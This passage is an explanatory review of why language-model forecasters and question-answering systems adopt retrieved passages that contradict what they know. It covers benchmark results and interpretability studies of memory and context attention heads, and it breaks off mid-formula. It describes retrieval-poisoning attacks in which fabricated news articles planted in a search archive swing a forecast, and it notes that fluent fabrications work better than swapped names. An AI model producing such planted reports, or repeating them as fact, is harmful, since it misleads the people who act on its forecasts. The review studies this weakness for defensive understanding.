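# Why language models defer to retrieved context on questions about future events

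## What does it mean for a forecasting model to defer to what it retrieves?

A retrieval-augmented forecaster answers questions about future events by searching the news and giving what it finds to a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to produce text. The model reasons about the articles in writing, then gives a probability. Researchers and companies use such systems to forecast elections, economic releases, sports and share prices, and on one public benchmark the best now score about as well as the most accurate human forecasters. These systems need the news because a language model's training text ends at some date, so the model has little or no information about later events. But anyone can publish an article, so false reports as well as true ones can influence the forecast.

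In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) asked a forecaster built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, "Will Tether be insolvent in 2025?" Tether issues a stablecoin, a digital token with a target value of one dollar. The system drew on whatever the model had learned in training about Tether, cryptocurrency firms and how often companies fail, and on news from an archive of 17.4 million articles. It could retrieve only articles that a web crawler had collected in the sixty days before the forecast date. It gave a probability of 0.15. This was reasonable, since the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, implied 0.09 at that date, and Tether did not become insolvent. After Lu and Zhang added five fabricated articles to the archive, the same system answered 0.95.

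### From the question to the probability

Lu and Zhang took their design from one that Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built around GPT-4 in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024).

The system first gives a language model the question and some background, and the model writes queries for a news search. Halawi and colleagues found that when they simply asked for queries, the model missed considerations that matter to a good forecast, so they also had it break the question into sub-questions and write a query for each. For an election, this adds searches for campaign finances and economic indicators to the obvious search for polls. Lu and Zhang's version uses five such queries plus the question itself, and retrieves the twenty articles closest to them in meaning. A second, smaller model measures that closeness by turning text into lists of numbers.

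Next, a language model rates each article's relevance from 1 (irrelevant) to 6 (most relevant), and the system drops articles with low scores. To save money, Halawi and colleagues showed the rating model only the title and the first 250 words. Lu and Zhang's standard forecaster keeps up to ten articles that score 4 or more. The model then summarizes each remaining article, using at most eight bullet points in Lu and Zhang's case.

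The model forecasts only at this stage. Lu and Zhang prompt it to give at least three reasons why the answer might be no and three why it might be yes, rate the strength of each, and then give a number. Halawi and colleagues got their best results with a prompt that instructs the model to argue from both the retrieved information and its pre-training knowledge, then check itself for over- or underconfidence against historical frequencies.

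Since a language model gives somewhat different answers each time, the system asks it several times and combines the results. Lu and Zhang drew five forecasts and took the median. Halawi and colleagues drew six, from two versions of GPT-4, and used a trimmed mean, which leaves out the extremes. Both methods guard against one stray run, but not against a misleading article that the model reads in every run.

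No step in this sequence tests whether an article is true. Under the rating prompt, the model judges only relevance and does not need to consult any outside source. A detailed report of a bankruptcy that never happened is highly relevant to a question about bankruptcy, and a faithful summary will repeat the false claim.

The leading systems of 2026 search far more. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents (copies of a model that can call a search tool as they work) research the same question independently. Each agent chooses its next query based on what the last one returned. A supervisor agent then reviews their reasoning for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them, often to look up a historical frequency or fact-check an agent's assertion. These searches are the closest any of these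 designs comes to verification. A final statistical correction pushes the combined probability away from 0.5, because language models tend to hedge.

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that xAI's entry gave its Grok model a question and search tools, generated eight forecasts and averaged them. The company Cassi kept closer to the 2024 pipeline, with sub-questions, filters for relevance and recency, and an ensemble of models. It also has a model review any forecast that disagrees strongly with the market price. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that Cassi's system leads the institute's benchmark and that its accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate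 predictions. However, the comparison rests on an extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, rebuilt the Bridgewater and xAI designs from their published descriptions. In their version of the AIA Forecaster, ten agents each run up to six searches and retrieve five passages per search. A simple forecaster in the same study searches once and retrieves five passages.

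### The terms, and how to score a forecast

Stored knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without being given any source text. Researchers also call it parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Context is the text the model is given for one question, including any passages retrieved by a search. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data cover little or nothing. OpenAI gives 31 May 2024 for its o3 model, though Alur and colleagues caution that a single date is a simplification.

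A context-memory conflict arises when a passage contradicts the answer that the model gives without it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from conflicts between passages, such as two reports that disagree about Tether's reserves, and from inconsistent stored knowledge, which makes a model's answer change with the wording of the question. Finding context-memory conflicts requires knowing how the model answers without the passage, so *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) first collects a model's answers with no document, then keeps only the questions where the document contradicts the model's answer. For Llama 2 7B, this kept 82 percent of one set of questions about news stories and 33 percent of a set of trivia questions. Context-following means giving the answer that the passage supports, and its rate is the share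 of conflict cases in which the model does this.

Forecasting has counterparts to these measurements. The model makes a closed-book forecast without retrieved passages, and a clean forecast from retrieved news to which nobody has added anything, such as the 0.15 for Tether. The difference between these two forecasts measures the effect of ordinary news on the probability. The difference between the clean forecast and one made after tampering measures the effect of the tampering.

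The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. For the clean Tether forecast the two possible scores were:

Tether stays solvent: (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225
Tether fails: (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225

A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. A better simple strategy is to always answer with the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind happen. Of Lu and Zhang's 500 questions, 15 percent resolved YES. Someone who answered 0.15 every time would get a large penalty on the 15 percent that resolved YES and a small one on the other 85 percent, for an average of about 0.127.

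On that scale, retrieval has a mixed record. Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.206 with an unmodified GPT-4 and no news, and 0.186 once it had news. On 76 benchmark questions drawn from prediction markets, Alur and colleagues report 0.116 without search and 0.085 with their agents' searches, in runs where the model could not see market prices. Their weakest search method, by contrast, did barely better than none on the wider benchmark. And Lu and Zhang's small Qwen forecaster got worse. It scored 0.159 closed-book and 0.250 with retrieved news, which is no better than answering 0.5 throughout. (The question sets differ, so these figures allow comparisons within each study and not between them.)

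### Three meanings of "defer"

That last result is hard to describe simply as "deference", because the word covers at least three kinds of behaviour, only two of which are faults.

Deferring to the news can mean using information that the model lacks, which is the purpose of retrieval. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024) notes that search can supply timely information that the training data do not contain. Alur and colleagues give the example of a market on whether xAI would release Grok 4 before the end of 2025. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced a release for just after 4 July. The market's implied probability jumped to between 95 and 99 percent, and the question resolved YES in July. A model whose training ended in 2024 could not have known about the announcement, and a forecaster that relied on its stored knowledge and stayed near its earlier estimate would have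 been wrong.

A model overweights a report when the report is genuine and relevant but the forecast moves further than the report justifies. Lu and Zhang's clean runs look like overweighting. With retrieval, the Qwen forecaster ranked questions slightly better. The chance that it gave a randomly chosen question that resolved YES a higher forecast than one that resolved NO rose from 0.707 to 0.722, so the news probably carried some information. But its average forecast rose from 0.33 to 0.49, although only 15 percent of the events happened. Lu and Zhang suggest that the model "treats any on-topic evidence as strong evidence". Using a stricter relevance filter and a prompt that stressed base rates lowered the Brier score to 0.184, which was still worse than the closed-book result.

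In unchecked repetition, the model accepts an article's claim as fact and reasons from it without checking whether the reported event took place. Suppose a wire report states that Tether has filed for bankruptcy. If the filing is real, a forecast close to 1 is sensible and does not overweight the report. If the filing is invented, the same forecast is badly wrong, because the model accepted the report as true before weighing any evidence. Zhang and Stadie observe that the forecasting task requires a model to weigh evidence but not to check it, and that the models they tested do not check it unprompted.

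The two faults need different fixes. Teaching a model to change its forecasts less would help with overweighting, but it would also weaken the model's response to a real announcement like Musk's. A model that could verify reports would be better protected against fabricated ones, but might still overweight news that is true but weak evidence. You also can't tell from a large shift in a probability alone which fault caused it, or whether there is a fault at all.

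*When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) uses "defer" in another sense. It examines when an agent should "defer to an external prior", which means adopting a probability from outside. A model that defers to retrieved context still has to derive the probability from what the passages report.

### The argument from missing knowledge

The research on context-memory conflict offers what looks like a simple explanation of why forecasters might be so easy to mislead. It runs as follows:

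1. Language models yield to context where their stored knowledge is weak.
2. They have no stored answer about future events.
3. So nothing in them resists a planted passage, that is, a false report that someone publishes in order that a forecaster will retrieve it.

The second premise is close to true by definition, at least for events whose outcomes were not already settled by anything in the training text. Zhang and Stadie also checked it for the period their questions covered. They asked five current models, without retrieval, about roughly twenty dated events of 2026, and all of them answered "unknown" every time.

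The first premise, which comes from experiments on factual questions, is more open to doubt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 experiment, in which models kept their stored answer 47 percent of the time, with a 2024 experiment, in which they followed the passage 96 percent of the time, and attributes the difference to the quality of the passages. If the way a passage is written matters that much, weak stored knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Findings about factual questions also may not carry over to forecasts. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflict between a passage and stored knowledge had minimal effect on tasks that required little or no knowledge, and a considerable effect on tasks that relied on it heavily. A forecast requires both the passage and a good deal of background knowledge.

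The step to the conclusion seems to me the weakest part of the argument, because a model with no stored answer may still have stored knowledge that bears on the question. A model can't have stored whether Tether will fail next year, but it may well have learned that most firms survive any given year, that rumours about stablecoins are common, and what usually precedes a bankruptcy. Halawi and colleagues prompt the model for this sort of knowledge. A model that uses it could have grounds to discount a surprising report.

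A passage that names Lyon as the capital of France contradicts a model's stored answer, and one of the two must be wrong. But a closed-book forecast of 0.05 is compatible with a retrieved report that the event is now under way, because unlikely events do happen and the report may be the first news of one. A forecasting model is therefore sometimes right to defer to what it retrieves, and a high rate of deference does not show on its own that the model has no resistance to retrieved text.

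A model would show full deference to what it retrieves if its initial view had no effect on whether the retrieved text changed its forecast. Equally persuasive planted reports would succeed as easily when the model's background knowledge makes the event nearly impossible as when it leaves the question open. The model's closed-book forecast, made without retrieval, would not help us predict which of its forecasts an attacker could overturn.

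## When do models follow a passage that contradicts what they know?

The argument from missing knowledge starts from the premise that language models follow context when their stored knowledge is weak. The evidence comes from questions that already have answers, such as who directed a film. In nearly all the experiments, researchers record a model's answer without any context, then ask again with a passage that supports a different answer.

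Many of these studies report the result as a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = stored answers ÷ (stored answers + answers taken from the passage)

Suppose a model is given 100 passages that contradict its stored answers. It gives its stored answer 30 times, the passage's answer 50 times and something else 20 times. Its memorization ratio is 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5 percent, and its context-following rate is 50 percent. The ratio ignores the 20 answers that match neither source. A low ratio also doesn't necessarily show that the model gave up a stored answer, because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, it may never have learned the original answer.

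### Swapped names and fluent falsehoods

The early results seemed to contradict each other. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by replacing the answer wherever it occurred in a passage. In a passage about the First World War, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and the model still answered that the United States had fought Germany. Their main model was T5, an older language model they had trained further to answer questions from retrieved passages. They counted only questions it answered correctly when the passage was unaltered.

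*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* gives the share of stored answers in this experiment as 47 percent, the figure quoted earlier, but the main results contain no such overall rate. A model trained on one set of questions went back to its stored answer up to 20 percent of the time, and a model trained on questions about news stories did so up to 75 percent. In one set of runs, the memorization ratio was 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had appeared in the training data, and 1.5 percent on those whose answers had not. This is early support for the premise that models defer to the passage where they know little. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15 percent at 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent at 11 billion.

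However, T5's training may partly explain why it ignores passages that contradict what it has memorized. Longpre and colleagues found that the less relevant the passages were during training, the more often the model later ignored a passage. A model that has often seen useless passages may learn to rely on what it has memorized instead.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the way the passages were made affected the results, because swapping a name leaves clues to the original. In their example, a sentence says that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answers "Washington D.C." They therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. One says that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a royal palace and the government's website. To check that each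 model's answers were stable, they also showed it the supporting text it had written itself, and dropped any question where its answer changed.

In tests of both kinds of passage on the same models, the models mostly kept their stored answers when the passage had swapped names and mostly gave them up when it was fluent text. When the models saw two fluent contradicting passages and none supporting the stored answer, the memorization ratio was 3.7 percent for ChatGPT, 8.9 percent for GPT-4 and 15.8 percent for Google's PaLM 2. ChatGPT's result matches the 96 percent rate of following context that later papers quote. Because both tests used the same models, comparing them gives much better evidence about the effect of wording than comparing the 2021 and 2023 papers, which tested very different models.

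Most of these questions came from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). Each question is based on an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and is listed with the monthly views of its subject's Wikipedia page. Researchers use those views as a rough measure of how often the fact appeared in a model's training data. In the paper's experiments, retrieval helped most with little-known subjects, where models' stored knowledge is poorest.

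A subject's popularity had a clear effect once a model saw evidence for both answers. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its stored answer and one contradicting it, the memorization ratio rose to around 60 to 65 percent, and to 80 percent for the most popular subjects. With two contradicting passages and one supporting passage, the ratio was still 50 percent. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found a similar tendency in an older type of model, which leaned towards the original answer when the researchers altered only some of the passages. When they altered every passage, memorization fell to between 2 and 15 percent.

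Real searches often return mixed evidence. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) took questions that have a single factual answer and had people read up to ten Google results for each. About 25 percent of the questions produced conflicting answers. A test with one false passage is therefore harsher than many real searches, where other results may support the model's original answer.

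### How sure the model is, and how wrong the passage is

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured the model's confidence in its own answer and the size of the error in the passage, both of which earlier studies had treated as all or nothing. They report 1,294 questions on drug dosages, news, dates, sports records, names and locations, although the sizes they list for the six sets add up to 1,278. For each question, they took a genuine document that contained the answer and altered it to varying degrees. They multiplied dosages, records and figures in the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. They gave each name a slight, a significant and a comical change, turning Bob Green into Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle and Blob Lawnface.

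They gave six models the altered documents and an instruction to answer the question using the retrieved context. The instruction was a standard prompt from widely used retrieval software. The table covers the cases where the model's unaided answer was correct and the document was wrong.

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Adopted the false answer | Gave some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
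| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |

The paper also reports a "context bias" of 30.4 percent for GPT-4o and 15.7 percent for Claude Opus. These figures are about half those in the table, even though the paper defines the term to cover the same cases, so the two sets should not be mixed.

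These models followed documents selectively. GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 90 percent of the time when its own answer was wrong and the document was right, compared with 61 percent when the document was wrong. One possible reason for the gap is that models probably know the facts they get right better than the ones they get wrong. Another is that a true value is often more plausible than an altered one.

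Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability a model assigned to the words of its unaided answer, which they could do only for the three models that expose these probabilities. Models followed the context less often as their confidence rose, with slopes between −0.1 and −0.45 depending on the domain. An increase in probability from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the context-following rate by about 32 percentage points at the steepest slope and by 7 at the shallowest.

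They also found that models were clearly less likely to adopt larger alterations. For alterations of the same size, Claude Opus adopted the false value 30 percent less often than GPT-4o. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg unaided, but the correct answer was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg, but answered 20 again when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. A model that does not know the right answer can apparently still find extreme values implausible, and a forecaster would need to do something similar with a false report.

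The 238 news questions come closest to forecasting. They ask for numbers from Associated Press stories of March 2024, and the six models answered only 6 to 11 percent correctly without an article, compared with 91 to 97 percent when given the true one. Wu and colleagues don't state how often the models adopted a false number on these questions. That rate can't be worked out from the table, which covers only cases in which the model already knew the answer, or about 21 of the 238 news questions for GPT-4o. The headline figure of 61 percent therefore comes almost entirely from questions on which models have stored knowledge.

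The paper names news as a domain in which context-following depended little on the model's confidence. But that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Llama 3 gave its unaided news answers an average probability of 0.61 and got 7 percent of them right. A high probability may only reflect a plausible guess, so the confidence slopes don't measure exactly how knowledge affects deference.

Models adopted false answers less often when they also received related documents. In a separate comparison by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 58 percent of the time when given only the altered document, and 38 percent when given four related ones as well. Claude Opus's rate fell from 29 to 24 percent. The added documents also lowered accuracy when the original document was correct.

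### Genuine documents and wrong answers

All these experiments give a false passage to a model that is often right, but retrieval is supposed to correct a model's wrong answer with a true document. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* tested this case, using conflicts in which the model's answer was wrong and a genuine document gave the correct one. For example, a model asked what disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873 answers malaria, but the document says he caught cholera.

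Across six sets of questions, three openly available models rarely repeated their original wrong answers, doing so in 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases. For Llama 2 7B, the rate was 0.8 percent on questions about news stories. On average, Llama 2 7B gave the correct answer in 77 percent of cases and switched to a different wrong answer in 21 percent.

In the few cases where the model kept its wrong answer, that answer often appeared somewhere in the document. One question was about the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model kept its original answer, Beyoncé. Depending on the question set, the wrong answer appeared in the document in 32 to 88 percent of the cases where Llama 2 7B kept it, compared with 5 to 28 percent of all conflict cases. The researchers then added the model's wrong answer to the prompt after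 the words "Unrelated text". On one set of questions, this alone raised the share of retained errors from 0.4 to 12 percent.

The study can't show how models treat false documents, because all of its documents were true. It also kept only questions the models had answered wrong, which selects for weak knowledge. Still, it fits a pattern in the earlier experiments, where models kept a stored answer more often when something in the text pointed to it. The sentence about London also mentioned the Washington Monument, and GPT-4 kept its stored answer far more often when one of its passages supported it. For a forecaster, this suggests that the other articles in a search could matter as much as the model's own knowledge.

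### After the model has given its own answer

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, tested much newer models on 450 PopQA questions, split equally into three groups by page views. It paired each question with one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (The real director of this obscure film was Gus Trikonis.) In the simplest condition, the models saw only the false sentence and then the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent.

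In another condition, the model first answered the question unaided. Its answer stayed in the conversation, and the next message told it that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. The overall rate of giving the false answer fell to 85.1 percent for Claude and 84.0 percent for GPT-5.5. The table shows each model's rate for the least and most viewed subjects.

| Model | Sentence alone, least viewed | Sentence alone, most viewed | After own answer, least viewed | After own answer, most viewed |
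|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When the models saw only the sentence, the subject's popularity made almost no difference for four of the five. The exception was Llama, which resisted false sentences about well-known subjects even then. Some of the false answers it rejected were absurd, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. After the models had given their own answers, popularity made a difference of more than 20 points for every model except Gemini.

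The experiment changed two things at once, so it doesn't show that committing to an answer makes a model use its knowledge. The model could see its own answer, and the prompt announced a disagreement, which the simpler condition did not. Another version put everything in a single message that told the model what it had previously said, without announcing a disagreement, and GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer 98.2 percent of the time and Claude 94.2 percent. Either the model must have given the answer in an earlier turn or the notice of disagreement matters, and the study can't separate these explanations.

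Page views are also a crude measure of knowledge. Unaided, the five models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so many of the answers they committed to were wrong. A better test compares the questions a model got right unaided with those it got wrong, which the study does for the single-message version. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer on 98.2 percent of the questions it had got right and 98.3 percent of those it had got wrong. For Claude, the rates were 93.2 and 95.4 percent. Only Llama showed a large gap, giving the false answer on 56.6 percent of the questions it had got right and 83.0 percent of those it had got wrong.

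The forecasting pipelines described earlier mostly resemble the condition in which the sentence appeared alone, because the model reads a surprising report without its own closed-book forecast in context.

### What the model has been told to do

A reader who sees "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" followed by "Who directed Supercock?" may reasonably treat this as a reading exercise and answer David Nutter, whatever they know about the film. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested how much the instructions matter by giving the same models 100 of the questions with explicit directions. When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five gave the false answer essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate of false answers fell to 6.1 percent for GPT-5.5, 7.6 percent for Claude and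 11.8 percent for Gemini. Llama still gave the false answer 50.6 percent of the time and DeepSeek 70.8 percent.

Under these directions, Claude never gave the false answer about the most viewed subjects. It knew the correct answers but almost never used them when it saw the sentence alone. Wu and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect. GPT-4 followed the context less when the prompt let it use reasonable judgment than when the prompt required strict adherence, and the model's confidence made more of a difference under the looser prompt.

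*Task Matters* gives reason to doubt that instructions alone determine whether a model follows the passage. It tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller models on the same conflicts under different tasks, from copying a sentence out of the passage to answering from stored knowledge alone. One question concerns the cause of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model's stored answer is a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible contradicting passage attributes the grooves to the gravity of Mars and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party. Told to rely only on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 percent when the passage agreed with its stored answer, 71.8 percent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 percent when the passage contradicted it plausibly.

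That is a much larger failure than GPT-5.5's 6.1 percent under a similar instruction, but the studies used different models and materials. *Task Matters* used whole passages instead of single sentences, and it drew on questions with more than one acceptable answer. Its plausible contradictions are therefore documented rival answers, and it might be reasonable for them to influence a model's answer. The reverse instruction, to answer only from the passage, didn't work perfectly either. Under it, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradicting passage than with one that agreed with its stored answer, whereas the five models in the 2026 preprint almost always complied. Changing the strength of the instruction raised or lowered the scores, but they were still higher with agreeing passages than with contradicting ones.

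No instruction in these experiments matches a forecasting prompt. One task in *Task Matters* requires both sources, but the model has to report two rival answers side by side instead of combining them into one probability.

### Does weak knowledge cause the deference?

Models follow context where their knowledge is weak. They changed nearly all their wrong answers when given a genuine document, and they answered almost every news question from the article. But if weak knowledge were the reason they follow context, they would follow it noticeably less where their knowledge is strong. When given a single fluent passage and no instruction to doubt it, the newest models tested followed it almost as often on well-known subjects as on obscure ones. The gap was 1.3 points for Claude and 0.6 for GPT-5.5.

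Those small gaps may understate the effect of a model's knowledge, for two reasons. When a model follows the passage nearly every time, there is little room for a difference to appear, so a harder test might reveal one. Wu and colleagues also found that confidence mattered when they used an ordinary retrieval prompt and the model had not already committed to an answer. However, their models were older and their false values were often extreme, which would have given the models more opportunity to use what they knew. The strength of a model's knowledge probably does affect how far it defers, but the effect seems to depend on whether the passage, the conversation or the instructions prompt the model to use that knowledge.

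A better explanation for most of the deference in ordinary retrieval may be that models treat the supplied text as the source they are supposed to answer from. This would explain why GPT-5.5 names the wrong director as readily when it knows the right one as when it doesn't, and why changing the instruction can have a larger effect than any difference in popularity.

If this is right, missing knowledge is the wrong explanation for a real weakness. A forecasting model might accept a planted report about Tether even if it had a firm stored answer to the question, so newer training data alone would not protect it. The olanzapine example also suggests that a model without a stored answer would not necessarily be defenceless. However, an instruction to use its own knowledge lets a model return to a stored fact when the question is about a film's director, whereas for Tether's future it could only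 return to an estimate, and none of these experiments measured how firmly a model holds an estimate.

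## What happens inside a model when a passage and its memory disagree?

A model's answers alone can't show why it repeats the wrong director's name from a passage when it learned the right one in training. The model might fail to retrieve the right name once the passage supplies a different one, or it might retrieve both and give more weight to the one in the passage. To tell these apart, researchers switch off or amplify parts of a model and see how its answer changes. This requires access to the model's parameters, so most of this work uses small models that anyone can download.

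### Recall, copying and the final score

A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them in two steps. First, attention heads add information from earlier positions in the text to the current vector, giving more weight to the positions they calculate to be more relevant. Then a feed-forward network processes each position separately and adds information associated with what the vector already represents. At the word "France", this can include facts about France that the model learned in training.

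new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Some parts of the network may have raised the score of one answer and other parts the score of another. If a passage claims that Rome is the capital of France, the balance between the two answers is:

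P(Rome) ÷ P(Paris) = exp(logit of Rome − logit of Paris)

If the passage's answer, Rome, has a logit of 3 and the stored answer, Paris, has a logit of 2, Rome is about 2.7 times as probable. A model set to output its most probable token will answer "Rome" every time. So a model can have a context-following rate near 100 percent even when its stored answers are a fairly close second.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced this example through GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1,200 attention heads. They disabled groups of neighbouring layers, then blocked the final position's access to particular words in the prompt. Disabling the early feed-forward networks greatly changed the answer's probability, while disabling the late ones had little or no effect. Information from the question reached the final position during the early and middle layers, first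 the attribute requested (a capital) and then the country. Information about the possible answers reached it in the middle and late layers.

When the model was going to answer "Paris" despite a false sentence containing the words "Rome" and "France", blocking its access to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, but blocking its access to "France" made "Paris" less probable. So the false sentence also helped the model recall the true answer by mentioning the country.

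Attention heads take part in both recall and copying. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head in the smallest GPT-2 model that maps a country to its capital and is inactive on unrelated tasks. Copying often relies on induction heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes these as heads that select an earlier token because of a pattern in the context. If "the capital of France is" occurs twice, an induction head can find the word that followed it the first time and raise that word's score without using any stored facts about France.

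*Memory vs. Context?* applied the final scoring step to the intermediate vectors of 31 models to see which answer each layer would have given. In every model family, the scores of the passage's answer and the remembered answer separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL two sentences, one naming Paris and one naming Rome. It chose Paris 97.6 percent of the time, but it now copied "Paris" from the text instead of recalling it. This may partly explain why the models in the previous section kept their stored answers more often when something in the text supported them.

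### The early account: memory heads and context heads

In the first explanation of these conflicts, different attention heads perform recall and copying. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with the wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts, such as one stating that the capital of Poland is London. For each head in the openly available model Pythia-1.4b, they calculated how much its output raised the logit of the true capital relative to the false one. They called a head a "memory head" if it favoured the true capital and an "in-context head" if it favoured the false one. Later papers call in-context heads "context heads".

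Multiplying the output of a single memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26 to 86 percent and lowered the share of memorized answers from 43 to 4 percent. Before the change, the model was more likely to give the memorized capital for countries that appeared often in its training data. Afterwards this difference disappeared, which suggests that much of the effect of familiarity passed through that head.

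However, a negative multiplier makes the head work against the stored answer, so the result overstates the effect of removing the head. Amplifying the head raised the share of memorized answers only to 50 percent. The intervention also failed on a broader set of facts, such as which company makes a product, where it made both memorized and in-context answers less frequent. Yu and colleagues examined the head's parameters and found that it mainly promoted geographical words, so it looked more like a store of geography than a general control over how much the model relies on memory.

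Jin and colleagues found more general heads by looking for groups of them. They replaced the false capital in the passage with a meaningless placeholder, recorded how each head's output changed, and put the changed output back into the original run to measure its effect on the answer. They then removed the heads that worked against the answer they wanted. Across eight models, removing context heads, which favor the passage, raised the average share of stored answers about capitals from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. Removing memory heads, which favor the stored answer, raised the share of answers from the passage from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. The heads identified using capitals also had some effect on questions about official languages and continents. But Jin and colleagues warned that these heads might have other functions, and they did not test what other abilities the models lost when the heads were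 removed.

### One head can carry both signals

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether a head keeps its role when the false claim stays the same but the text around it changes. They gave Gemma-2b, a small Google model, false capitals either in a single sentence or in a fluent paragraph with supporting detail. The table shows how the probability of the false answer changed when they removed each of four influential heads.

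| Head removed (layer, head) | False claim in one sentence | False claim in a fluent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With the single sentence, removing any of these four heads made the false answer more probable, so all four had been lowering its probability. The last two heads had the opposite effect with the fluent paragraph, where removing either one made the false answer less probable. Li and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that a single head contributes to both stored and contextual answers, and the balance depends on the input it receives from earlier layers.

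Removing almost any whole layer produced a similar reversal. The stored answer became less probable when there was no passage and more probable when there was a fluent false one. I find this less convincing than the result for individual heads, because the stored answer starts with a probability of only 0.03 under the fluent passage, so almost any damage to the network could raise it.

Superposition also makes interventions hard to combine. Under the fluent passage, removing the most helpful component raised the stored answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Each removal changes the input to later layers, so a component that was harmful in the original run may be useful in the altered one.

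Li and colleagues ran the model twice. They recorded the outputs of a few reliable heads in the first run, then added scaled copies of those outputs in the second. With fluent false passages on six topics, this raised Gemma's average rate of correct stored answers from 0.2 to 73.4 percent, close to the 78.1 percent it achieved with no passage. They chose the heads using four examples about capitals, but the method also worked for athletes' sports and book authors. Jin and colleagues' method reached 42.4 percent on the same test.

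Gemma almost never gave the stored answers when given a fluent passage, but a small change to its internal signals brought most of them back. This is strong evidence that, at least for these facts, the passage outweighed the model's knowledge without erasing it.

The paper includes a mathematical model of how one head can come to do both jobs. It considers a very small network that must learn to recall facts and to copy words, and shows that training can build both abilities into the same head. Given a conflict, the head produces the stored answer if

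exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

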